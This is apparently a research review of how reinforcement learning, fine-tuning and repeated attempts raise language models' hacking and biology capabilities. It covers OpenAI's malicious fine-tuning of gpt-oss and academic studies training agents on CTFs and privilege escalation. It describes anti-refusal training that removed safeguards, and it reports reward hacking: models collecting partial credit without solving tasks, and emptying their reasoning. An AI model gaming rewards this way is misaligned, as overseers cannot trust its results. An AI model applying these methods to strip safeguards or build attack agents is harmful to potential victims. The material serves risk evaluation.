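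The base model's success rate probably matters more. A test with k attempts can reveal a new ability only on tasks that the base model solves less than about once in k tries. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of the problems within 256 attempts, so no training method could have added more than 3.8 points. Yuan and colleagues show the effect of difficulty most clearly. They compared one trained model with its starting model, and as the number of attempts increased, the gap between the two shrank on easy problems and grew on hard ones. An average over a benchmark of mixed difficulty would have hidden this difference.

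RL needs some successes to learn from, as well as hard tasks. The clearest gains appeared where a hard task was built from easier ones that the model could sometimes solve and that training rewarded, as with nested functions. Competition mathematics doesn't come with rewarded easier steps, so someone has to add them, for instance by rewarding intermediate progress.

The evidence on training length is the least settled. Yue and colleagues' longest run used 128 problems per step, so its 450 steps made nearly 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems and by 3 points on unseen ones. The model was mostly memorising its training set by then, so its falling score over many attempts shows the effect of prolonged RL on too few problems. The run did not test the same number of steps with a steady supply of new problems.

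## The direct comparison on hacking tasks: OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls this procedure malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The paper's hacking experiments allow an unusually direct comparison of methods because they used reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, a scaffold and repeated attempts on the same model.

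### A test for a release decision

Developers of open models had usually estimated a model's potential for harm from how often it refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker would train the refusals away or train directly for harm. OpenAI therefore wanted to estimate the worst case before releasing the weights.

OpenAI assessed the model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model counts as "High" if it significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm. In biology, for example, it would have to give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model as prepared for release was below High in all three categories (biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement).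 The study tested whether further training could take it to High in biology or hacking. It left out self-improvement, where the model was far from the threshold and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

The study's "base model" is the released gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters. OpenAI had already given it extensive RL on reasoning, programming and tool use, with techniques similar to those behind o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model in the comparison. Wallace and colleagues expected more RL to bring targeted improvements but not to change general ability dramatically.

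### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker with strong RL infrastructure, knowledge of machine learning, the means to collect training data on harmful tasks, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on it. The budget is a sizeable fraction of what the model itself cost to train. OpenAI puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

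The study also gives the attacker the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, and few real attackers would have anything as good. If RL with this software had produced a large gain, it would have been unclear how many attackers could repeat it. A small gain is more informative, if the data and the test were good enough to reveal a larger one.

MFT had two parts. The first, anti-refusal training, was an extra stage of RL that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With some tuning, it brought refusals close to 0% without lowering scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions. The second part trained the model to be good at biology or hacking.

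### Training and test tasks

Wallace and colleagues collected capture-the-flag hacking challenges from public competitions and sorted them by difficulty into high school, collegiate and professional sets, leaving a fourth set uncategorised. They trained the model on 264 challenges from the other three sets and kept the professional set for the final test. They decided when to stop training by tracking the model's score on Cybench, an open benchmark of hacking exercises, after removing challenges that overlapped with their other sets.

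The model worked in a terminal with common security tools installed and could browse the web. To keep it from looking up published solutions, the researchers had o3 search for sites that carried solutions or source code for the challenges, and blocked those sites entirely. They also blocked any page that contained the correct flag or, in most cases, the challenge's name. They saw no cheating through the browser.

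OpenAI ran 16 rollouts for each challenge and reported pass@12. Under the standard estimator, a challenge with one success in 16 counts as 75% solved, and a challenge with five or more counts as fully solved. Every score in the comparison therefore includes a fair amount of repeated sampling.

The final test also included five cyber ranges, one of medium difficulty and four easier. OpenAI ran 30 attempts at each. In some conditions, the model received a rough plan or part of the solution code.

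### What reinforcement learning added

RL appeared to raise the score on professional CTFs slightly, but the new score was within the old one's confidence interval. All the models, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply some success with hints, whereas OpenAI's model card states that no model solved any range even with them. The paper's figures are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released version, so they are not exactly comparable. According to the card, the hacking-trained model scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional CTFs.

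Every model failed every attempt on the ranges, so those results can't be used to compare methods. A method that doubled a very low success rate could still score zero. The results also don't rule out rare successes of the kind that RL amplifies, since thirty failures in thirty attempts on one range are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of almost 10% per attempt.

The professional CTFs were a better test, although pass@12 can hide greater reliability on challenges that the model already solves fairly often. If RL raised the success rate on a challenge from 20% to 40% per attempt, pass@12 would rise only from 93% to 99.8%. An increase from 1% to 5% would be much more visible, taking pass@12 from 11% to 46%. The measure is therefore better at revealing newly accessible solutions than greater reliability, which is what RL mostly added in the mathematics experiments.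 The training may have made gpt-oss noticeably better at challenges it could already solve sometimes, but the result is evidence against a large increase in the number of professional challenges it could solve within twelve tries.

### Demonstrations and a choice of next steps

For supervised fine-tuning, Wallace and colleagues ran an internal model, a precursor to o3, on the high school and uncategorised challenges and kept only its successful runs. They fine-tuned gpt-oss on the unedited runs. In a second version, they had gpt-oss reword each message before training, to bring the text closer to what it might have written itself. Neither version improved gpt-oss's score.

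This is distillation, which in mathematics can take a student well beyond its base model. Here the demonstrations probably added little. Even o3 scored only three points higher than the RL-trained gpt-oss on professional challenges. Many of the demonstrations must have covered tasks the student could already do, since OpenAI had stopped reporting results on high school challenges because they were too easy. The SFT data also left out the collegiate challenges, which the RL run included. The experiment shows that a modest set of demonstrations from a comparable model did not help, but it did not test expert solutions to hard challenges or self-training.

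OpenAI next tried a scaffold that sampled k possible next actions from the model at each step of a challenge, then had the model choose the best one. This brought only a minor gain. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, the method selects single actions instead of complete attempts, and the model itself does the selecting. At an intermediate step, the model has no signal showing which action will lead to the flag, so if it misjudges an approach when writing one action, it may well misjudge it again when comparing several.

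Wallace and colleagues report that none of their alternatives to RL added more than four percentage points, and that none would have raised gpt-oss to o3's level.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

A real attacker can often keep trying until something works, so Wallace and colleagues also plotted pass@k and extended the curve. They fitted the formula

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right),$$

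which gives a percentage. Here $p$ is the inferred success rate of one attempt, and $\alpha$ reduces the value of further attempts to allow for correlation between them. If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts count as fully independent and the formula is the usual one. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. From the fit, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

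They call the estimate naive, and it is very sensitive to the fit. The appendix does not give the values of $p$ and $\alpha$, but a $p$ of 7% and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, for example, would give roughly 367 attempts. With the same $p$, an $\alpha$ of 0.55 lowers the estimate to about 210, while 0.45 raises it to about 700. If the curve is fitted to the 16 rollouts per challenge that the model card describes, 367 is also more than twenty times the number of attempts they made on each challenge.

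Another problem is that the formula rises towards 100% whatever the data, which assumes that every challenge will eventually be solved. With the model, challenge and set-up fixed, separate attempts are independent, so the curve flattens mainly because some challenges are much harder than others, and extra attempts add little once the easy ones are solved. If gpt-oss had no practical chance of solving 30% of the challenges, it would never reach 75%. The target is also loosely chosen. The appendix offers 75% as an example, and the plot's caption mentions a human level of 50%, although the study had no human baseline for hacking.

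The paper estimates that hundreds of retries would raise the score to 75%, so the limit of four points can hardly apply to them. The estimate is rough, but if it is about right, retrying would be a far stronger method than any training OpenAI tried, at least for an attacker with a reliable check and plenty of compute. Wallace and colleagues consider that many attempts feasible for a well-resourced group working in private, such as one searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. On a live system, they expect the risk of detection to deter attackers who want to stay hidden.

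### Why more training changed so little

Wallace and colleagues justify their focus on RL partly by noting that SFT and scaffolding were "minimally effective" for hacking, but their own RL run was not clearly more effective. At twelve attempts per challenge, RL, SFT and the scaffold all left gpt-oss's performance roughly unchanged. OpenAI describes its RL software as adding new capabilities and calls incremental RL the most suitable approach for such an attacker, but the hacking results do not support this. The preference for RL must come from OpenAI's experience elsewhere.

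The paper gives three reasons for the small gain. First, gpt-oss never refused on the hacking tests even before this training, so there were no refusals to remove. Second, browsing was of little use. A model that classified the transcripts estimated that the trained agent did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and that browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Third, most of the remaining failures had little to do with hacking. The agent misunderstood the time limits on its tools, waited on slow commands, made formatting errors in tool calls, abandoned promising approaches, or guessed an answer when it should have kept working. OpenAI had already trained it heavily in general agentic work, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that further training on hacking tasks did not fix these problems.

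The third reason is only partly convincing. Under METR's guidelines, a formatting error in a tool call would count as a spurious failure. Giving up too early also looks more like a habit than a lack of knowledge. Training on whether the agent found the flag should discourage both, because they reduce the reward. They may have persisted because earlier training had already corrected the easy cases, or because the new run was too short or too narrow to correct them.

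The choice of challenges could have contributed. If OpenAI used a method like GRPO, gpt-oss learned nothing from challenges it always solved or never solved. It did well on the high school set, so it may have always solved many of those challenges, leaving far fewer than 264 to learn from. OpenAI has not said which algorithm it used or how often every attempt at a challenge earned the same reward, so this is only a possibility.

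Earlier training is still the most plausible main reason that RL had almost no effect in OpenAI's study. Open models with little or no previous training on hacking tasks have gained much more from such training, and Princeton researchers obtained larger gains on another model using methods that fit a small fixed budget. RL had already shaped the model in OpenAI's study, so RL on a model at an earlier stage should not be expected to have as little effect.

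### The contrast with biology

In biology, MFT made a large difference on some tests. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on public and internal biology questions, the anti-refusal data, and browsing tasks from Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long web searches. They added laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors, because the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding such errors.

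The trained model improved most on long written questions about biological threats. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the trained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and from browsing. The trained model still scored below the expert baseline of 54% on finding faults in laboratory protocols, despite training data made for that task, and below the 80th percentile of experts (36.4%) on a new test built from unpublished protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three tests.

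SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. With browsing, the trained model did about as well as o3 on average, and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open model.

These gains are a clear case of elicitation, because the model showed the knowledge once it stopped refusing. RL removed the refusals, but Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which SFT did the same in other open models. They got around refusals in the rival models in their comparison by resampling and using prompts designed for the purpose. They did not compare SFT with RL in biology, so their results don't establish that RL was necessary there.

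An evaluator could also provide browsing through scaffolding alone, and gpt-oss had already learned to use a browser before the study. OpenAI trained it to browse better because its earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised biology scores, but browsing barely helped on the hacking tasks. Training a model to search well can bring out a lot of capability on tasks that depend on finding facts, whereas the professional CTFs seem to have depended on long, careful work at the terminal.

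More attempts brought no further improvement in biology either, at least in the form the researchers tried. They had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and took the most popular answer. This kind of voting needs no verifier, but it works only if the right answer is already the most common one.

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether gpt-oss was weak in biology because it lacked knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original training text and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way, after training both models not to refuse requests. The two did about equally well on biology, so an attacker might gain little by quickly restoring the missing text. The researchers did not try this, and they list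 the omission as one way they could have underestimated the model.

### How far the study supports a worst case

OpenAI's Eric Wallace said publicly that the aim was a rough "upper bound" on possible harm from adversaries, Infosecurity Magazine reported. But OpenAI wrote in its model card that the hacking scores are probably lower bounds, because more scaffolding or better elicitation could raise them substantially. The second description is safer, because an upper bound would hold only for attackers who did no better than OpenAI.

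Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why someone else might get better results. Their training set was small and uneven, with many cryptography challenges but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were also basic. Other researchers have improved hacking agents by having one model track the overall state and delegate tasks to others, and an attacker could also combine different models or use specialised security software. None of these methods would need RL, and OpenAI's test of one scaffold is weak evidence that scaffolding in general is ineffective.

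Noise also limits the comparison, because some confidence intervals were several points wide, about as wide as the differences between the methods. The paper labels its hacking intervals as 95%, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of resampled results, which normally covers 90%. The resampling also varied only the attempts, not the challenges, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about how the model would do on a different set of challenges. With errors this large, the study can rule out a gain from RL of, say, thirty points, but it can't distinguish a gain of three points from none.

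The researchers gave no other model the same training. In biology, they compared a specially trained gpt-oss with other open models as released, which underestimates what an attacker could do with those models. For the release decision, this bias errs toward caution because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the alternatives. Even so, on most of the biology tests, some other open model scored about as well as gpt-oss had before the malicious training. The lack of a second trained model matters a good deal for comparing methods, because a model less thoroughly trained beforehand would have shown whether the flat hacking result came from the method or from gpt-oss.

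Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If every developer releases a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each release may look harmless while the overall level of danger rises to High.

### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, to comment on the method before the final experiments. According to OpenAI, they made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11. For example, it added training data on faulty protocols and reported more clearly which failures were refusals. It declined to apply a best-of-n scaffold to all the evaluations, because it had partly tested such scaffolds elsewhere and expected little gain from more runs. The study therefore only partly explored one of the least resource-intensive ways to estimate the worst case.

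METR (2025) later published an account of its review, which it did under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text. It limited the scope to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days. METR judged that OpenAI had followed five of its seven suggestions on elicitation, including all four urgent ones, but only two of its six requests for further tests and benchmarks.

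METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had published no clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI told METR that it decides by a holistic process. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said that it had internal thresholds for biology, registered in advance, but did not disclose them. This makes the study's central finding hard to verify, because readers can see how much training changed a score but not how much further it would have had to change for the model to count as High. In biology, the decision may have depended on a single test, since o3 had already exceeded the expert baselines on three of the four tests OpenAI used.

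METR also points to an actor outside the threat model. A biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker could retrain gpt-oss for legitimate purposes and publish the retrained model. Malicious actors could then misuse it without doing any RL themselves.

### The method after gpt-oss

OpenAI hoped that other developers would test their open models in the same way, and the idea now appears in published guidance. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. It would extend the analysis to other changes, such as merging the model with another or editing its weights directly. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) similarly assumes that an adversary will fine-tune models trained on biological data or probe their internal representations.

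The small gain in the gpt-oss study is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI's data, scaffolds and training run were as good as those of later attackers. Attackers have had access to the weights since August 2025 and have no deadline. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) asks how anyone can tell when an open release is too risky if evaluations are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out.

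The scores date from 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. OpenAI's results on CTFs rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. If the challenges were comparable, the November model reached about the level that gpt-oss would have needed an estimated 367 attempts to reach. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both hacking and biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A month later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

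An error of a few points in the estimated effect of RL did not affect the decision about gpt-oss, because the model was well below the threshold in hacking. The same error could change the decision for an open model close to the threshold, and a study of the same size would be too noisy to show which side of the threshold that model was on.

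## Training open models on hacking tasks: demonstrations, then reinforcement learning

RL added little to gpt-oss, probably because OpenAI had already trained it heavily with RL. Academic groups and small companies have trained open models that had more room to improve, and several report large gains. The clearest comparison comes from a study that tested one small model as released, after SFT, and then after RL.

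### One small model at three stages

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained Qwen3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on Linux privilege escalation. The agent starts with an ordinary user account and has to gain administrator rights. The flag is a random secret in a file that only the administrator can read. The researchers measured effort in rounds, each made up of one model response and the commands it issues. In the main results, each run was limited to 20 rounds.

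Normann and colleagues tested the models on an existing benchmark with 12 scenarios. To stop the models from memorising solutions, they wrote ten generators that produce new practice computers, each with one type of weakness and randomly chosen user names, passwords and file locations. They kept the benchmark's own passwords, paths and programs out of the generators and scanned every training transcript for them. Ten of the 12 scenarios share a type of weakness with the practice computers, and one has no close counterpart. The last scenario involves containers, which are isolated environments that share a host computer, and the researchers deliberately left its type of weakness out of training. They used a separate set of generated computers to make every training decision, then ran each model ten times on each benchmark scenario.

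The SFT stage used 2,000 successful transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger open model. RL then started from the fine-tuned model, using a variant of GRPO with eight rollouts per practice computer.

| Model | Successful runs out of 120 | Success rate within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B as released | 49 | 40.8% |
| After SFT | 95 | 79.2% |
| After SFT and RL | 112 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (the teacher) | 119 | 99.2% |
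| Claude Opus 4.7 | 120 | 100% |

SFT therefore added about 38 points and RL another 14. Two scenarios account for 11 of the RL model's 17 additional successes. The fine-tuned model had succeeded in five of ten runs on one and four of ten on the other, and the RL model succeeded in all ten runs on both.

In ten runs per scenario, the fine-tuned model solved 11 of the 12 at least once, so its pass@10 was about 92%, almost the same as the RL model's success rate on a single run. Apart from the container scenario, RL made the model reliable at tasks it could already do.

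Longer runs helped less than repeated ones. The fine-tuned model had typically run out of rounds on the two weak scenarios. But in a repeat of the test with 240 runs per model, raising the limit from 20 to 60 rounds increased its overall success rate only from 80.8% to 82.5%. The RL model reached 90.0% within 20 rounds. Extra rounds helped DeepSeek V3.2, a larger model without this training, much more.

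On the container scenario, the fine-tuned model never succeeded and the RL model succeeded twice in ten runs. If the two models were equally good at it, both successes would come from the RL model about 24% of the time, so this is very weak evidence of a new ability. In every failed run, the RL model noticed the weakness but could not fully exploit it. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B, an open model nearly eight times the size of Qwen3 4B, succeeded in all ten runs without this training. Normann and colleagues suspect that the small model lacks knowledge about containers, which practice on other weaknesses could not supply. Only one type of weakness was withheld from training, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well such training transfers in general.

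### Which demonstrations and which reward

Normann and colleagues compared six versions of their SFT data before settling on one. The teacher either saw a hidden solution to each practice task or worked only from what the student would see. The researchers then kept the teacher's reasoning in full, had it shortened, or removed it. The table gives success rates over 500 runs on unseen generated computers.

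| Reasoning in the demonstrations | Teacher saw the solution | Teacher did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Short | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

They think the uninformed teacher was more useful because it demonstrated how to explore and recover from mistakes, while an informed teacher can take steps that the student cannot infer. The comparison is slightly confounded because the teacher used its extended reasoning mode only when it worked without the solution. Still, the best and worst sets of demonstrations led to scores 22 points apart, a larger difference than the 14 points RL later added on the same kind of test. Trying only the worst set would have badly underestimated SFT.

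The RL results depended just as much on the training recipe. Every version rewarded the model for gaining administrator rights, and some added a bonus for using few rounds or little running time. The fine-tuned model started at 76%.

| Reward | Best checkpoint | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88% | 83% |
| Success and few rounds | 90% | 75% |
| Success and short running time | 90% | 87% |
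| All three | 87% | 79% |

Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the differences between the best checkpoints mean little. The later decline is more informative, because success stayed high on the practice computers but fell on unseen ones, a sign of overfitting. The agent trained with the bonus for few rounds often tried familiar attacks before seeing any evidence that they would work. After 1,000 steps it was no better than before RL, so an evaluator who tested only the final checkpoint would have concluded that RL added nothing. Normann and colleagues used the step-300 checkpoint from training with the running-time bonus.

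The reported cost of training was $121.08. Based on the reported running times, about $15 of this went to SFT and about $106 to RL. RL therefore cost about seven times as much as SFT for roughly a third of the gain. The total leaves out the teacher's transcripts, the trial runs and the testing, so repeating the whole project would cost more. Even so, an attacker or an evaluator could easily afford to train a model of this size.

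### The comparisons that are missing

Normann and colleagues did not try RL without SFT. They started with demonstrations because RL can reinforce only behavior that sometimes succeeds. But the released model succeeded in 41% of runs on the benchmark before any further training. If its success rate were the same on every practice task, 98% of groups of eight rollouts would contain both a success and a failure, which GRPO requires. RL might therefore have worked without SFT, and might have produced some of the 38 points credited to SFT.

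They did not test self-training either. The SFT stage used another model's transcripts and the RL stage used the model's own attempts, so the 14 points combine the effect of the reward with the effect of a new source of data. Fine-tuning the SFT model on its own successful runs would have separated the two effects. In Chaudhry's counting experiment, self-training scored 8 to 11 points lower than GRPO, but nobody has measured the difference on privilege escalation.

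The paper also gives no best-of-n scores for the released model. Five attempts would raise its score from 41% to about 93% if it had the same chance of solving every scenario, but would leave the score at 41% if it always solved some scenarios and never solved the rest.

The researchers also tested both models with three different prompts. The released model scored 42.1% with the detailed prompt in the repeat test, 25.4% with one that stressed efficiency and 21.7% with a minimal one. The RL model scored between 88.3% and 91.7% with all three. The detailed prompt had therefore already drawn out a good deal of the released model's ability, and measuring that model with the minimal prompt would have made training look about 20 points more effective. The researchers did not try putting worked examples in the prompt.

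### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

At least two groups had already used RL with automatic checks on an interactive security task in 2025, though Normann and colleagues knew of no such work. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) did so without an SFT stage in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. They wrote a generator for cryptography puzzles with hidden flags, covering 50 kinds of cipher or flaw, and gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a tool for running Python code. They then trained the model with GRPO for about 250 steps, each with eight rollouts on four puzzles.

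The model earned 1 point for the right flag and up to 0.8 more for a well-formed answer, a valid tool call and code that ran without errors. On harder puzzles it found the flag so rarely that it learned to collect the partial credit without trying to solve the puzzle. The researchers therefore trained it only on easy puzzles.

After training, pass@8 was between 88% and 90%, depending on whether the training prompts had included hints. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives two starting scores, 35% in its introduction and 10% in its tables. The gain would be 53 to 55 points from the first and 78 to 80 points from the second. However, the 10% score covers all 50 test puzzles, while the text describes the trained scores as results on the easy ones, so the two may not be comparable.

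Part of the improvement came from the model learning to run its code. The original model often wrote working code and then made up the output, which METR would call a spurious failure. But the model learned to format its answers and run its code mostly in the first 50 steps, while its success rate on the practice puzzles kept rising throughout training, from about 10% to 30% per attempt. It therefore seems to have learned more than formatting and tool use.

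The gains carried over only weakly to picoCTF, a collection of 120 public challenges of several kinds. Pass@8 rose by 11 points for the models that had received hints in training and by 1 point for the model that had not. Many of the challenges came with files that the agent could not handle well, which limited its improvement. Muzsai and colleagues did not train a model with SFT for comparison, so we cannot rule out that a few demonstrations of correct tool use might have produced much of the same gain.

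### The same walkthroughs, used in two ways

Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and GRPO on the same human demonstrations in *Pentest-R1*. They collected more than 500 walkthroughs of hacking exercises and had a language model reconstruct the thought behind each command, which produced about 14,000 steps. In SFT, the model learned to copy these steps. In the first stage of GRPO, it proposed four versions of the next step and earned more reward the more closely its command matched the expert's. Neither SFT nor this first stage used a live computer. In a second stage of GRPO, the model practised on InterCode-CTF, with a reward for finding the flag and smaller rewards for commands that worked.

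The starting model had 8 billion parameters and had already learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek's R1. Kong and colleagues tested it on Cybench and on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks, with three attempts at each task. The numbers of tasks solved, converted from percentages, were as follows.

| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
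| SFT on walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| GRPO on walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
| GRPO with live practice only | 3 | 4 |
| GRPO on walkthroughs, then live practice | 8 | 6 |

On the walkthroughs, GRPO beat SFT by two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. The rise from one task to eight on AutoPenBench is less likely to be chance. Kong and colleagues conclude that both stages are necessary, but they did not test SFT followed by live practice, the order that worked well for Normann and colleagues.

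SFT also lowered the share of intermediate steps that the model completed, from 29.7% to 23.7% on AutoPenBench and from 28.4% to 20.0% on Cybench, possibly because it replaced the model's own way of reasoning with thoughts that another model had generated to fit a human's commands. GRPO checked the command and the format, so the model could keep reasoning in its own way. If so, the drop is due more to these demonstrations than to SFT in general.

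### Reinforcement learning on security questions

Cisco trained a security model at a larger scale, though on a different kind of task. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cisco fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on about two million examples generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained it with GRPO on a mixture of security, mathematics and instruction-following tasks.

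RL raised scores by more than a point on only three of ten security tests. In two of these, the model had to match a reported vulnerability to a category of weakness, and its scores rose by 5.8 and 6.0 points. In the third, it had to extract attack techniques from reports. Its score rose by 9.7 points, but that test has only 60 items. On the other seven tests, the change ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.7. All ten tests involve answering questions or classifying text, and none requires the model to break into anything.

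The largest gains were outside security. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine facts from several documents, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 54.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute the low starting score mainly to poor instruction-following, not to missing knowledge or reasoning ability. RL brought out an ability that was hard to see after SFT on two million examples, even though the RL training data did not target this test. A large gain from RL can therefore result from a fault in the preceding SFT.

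Their first attempts at RL rewarded only the final answer, so the model learned to leave its reasoning empty or fill it with nonsense. They then added a penalty for missing, very short or repetitive reasoning.

### How far demonstrations alone can go

Other groups have got strong results on hacking tasks using SFT, with no RL stage of their own. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, turned 658 public CTFs into practice environments and collected successful runs from two open models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder. They kept at most two runs per solved challenge to avoid favouring easy ones, which left 486 runs. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on these runs raised its average score on 323 test challenges from 22.0% to 31.9%.

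The student slightly outscored both of its teachers, which reached 30.3% and 24.5% on the same tests. When the teachers were producing the training data, Zhuo and colleagues added a published solution to the prompt as a hint for some challenges, then removed it from the transcript. These hints raised DeepSeek's success rate on the practice challenges from 30.4% to 33.9% and Qwen3-Coder's from 23.9% to 32.5%. The flag check then discarded all the failed attempts. With hints and a verifier, a mediocre model can supply better demonstrations than its unaided score suggests. The student's score was still rising almost linearly when all the training data had been used, and the researchers name RL as a natural next step.

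Demonstrations can be generated without a working environment. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one copy of DeepSeek-V3-0324 play the hacker while another, which was given a published solution, made up the computer's responses. SFT on 9,464 of these simulated sessions raised Qwen3-32B's score on the same test challenges from 22.0% to 33.4%. That is slightly better than with the 486 real runs, but it took about 19 times as many examples.

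They also sampled up to five attempts per challenge from the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the released ones at every number of attempts. On NYU CTF Bench, a set of university-level challenges, the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model scored 7.7% with one attempt and 9.6% with two, against 2.0% and 3.0% before fine-tuning. Five attempts are too few to show whether the released models would catch up with more attempts, as base models often did in mathematics.

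Training a model on related tasks can make it worse at hacking. A 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned for software engineering averaged 12.7% on these tests, while a general model of the same size averaged 23.2%. SFT on the simulated sessions raised the software model's average to 26.3%. Evaluators should therefore not assume that heavy programming training has already brought out a model's hacking ability.

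The largest SFT-only project is also the most recent. In *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen models on 164,269 transcripts, mostly from security tasks and the rest from general programming. They kept only runs that had passed an automatic test, then audited these and removed any that had used leaked answers or tampered with the test. The main benchmark was CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. They also pooled results from three sets of CTFs.

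| Starting model | CyberGym before | CyberGym after | CTFs before | CTFs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.8% | 51.3% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.1% | 50.1% | 28.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5% | 63.2% | 45.5% | 52.2% |

Most of the best result, 63.2%, came from the starting model, as the new training added less than nine points. Before training, the model that gained the most had solved a third of the CTFs but less than a tenth of CyberGym, so its low starting score may have partly reflected a poor way of working rather than a lack of skill. A study of 200 tasks supports this. Before training, the model submitted more than one candidate solution on 49 tasks and more than ten on 20. After training, those counts fell to seven and two. The model solved more tasks with fewer guesses, so the improvement did not come from relying more on the verifier.

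SFT helped much less with the hardest tasks. ExploitBench measures how far an agent can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack, and none of the three models reached the top two of its five levels. Li and colleagues fine-tuned another Qwen model on this kind of task. The model then met 19.1% of the benchmark's technical goals, up from 13.0%, but still did not reach the top two levels. They did not try RL, so it is unclear whether RL would have taken the model further.

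### Comparing the gains

The gains in the next table are in percentage points. They come from different tests and cannot serve as a ranking.

| Study | Starting model | Source of demonstrations | Test | Gain from SFT | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Stronger open model | 12 privilege-escalation scenarios | 38 | 14, after SFT |
| Kong and colleagues | 8B model distilled from R1 | Human walkthroughs | AutoPenBench, 3 attempts | 0 | 21, without SFT |
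| Muzsai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | None | Cryptography puzzles, 8 attempts | Not tested | 53 to 80, without SFT |
| Yang and colleagues | 8B security model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 sets of security questions | Not reported | −3 to 10, after SFT |
| Zhuo and colleagues (real runs) | Qwen3-32B | Two open models with hints | 323 CTFs | 10 | Not tested |
| Zhuo and colleagues (simulated runs) | Qwen3-32B | Open model with published solutions | 323 CTFs | 11 | Not tested |
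| Li and colleagues | Three Qwen models | Mainly other models | CyberGym | 9 to 42 | Not tested |

RL looks most effective where there was no SFT or the SFT demonstrations were poor. SFT produced most of the gain when it used thousands of good demonstrations from a capable teacher. We would expect this pattern if the source of the demonstrations matters more than the training method, but no study varied the two independently.

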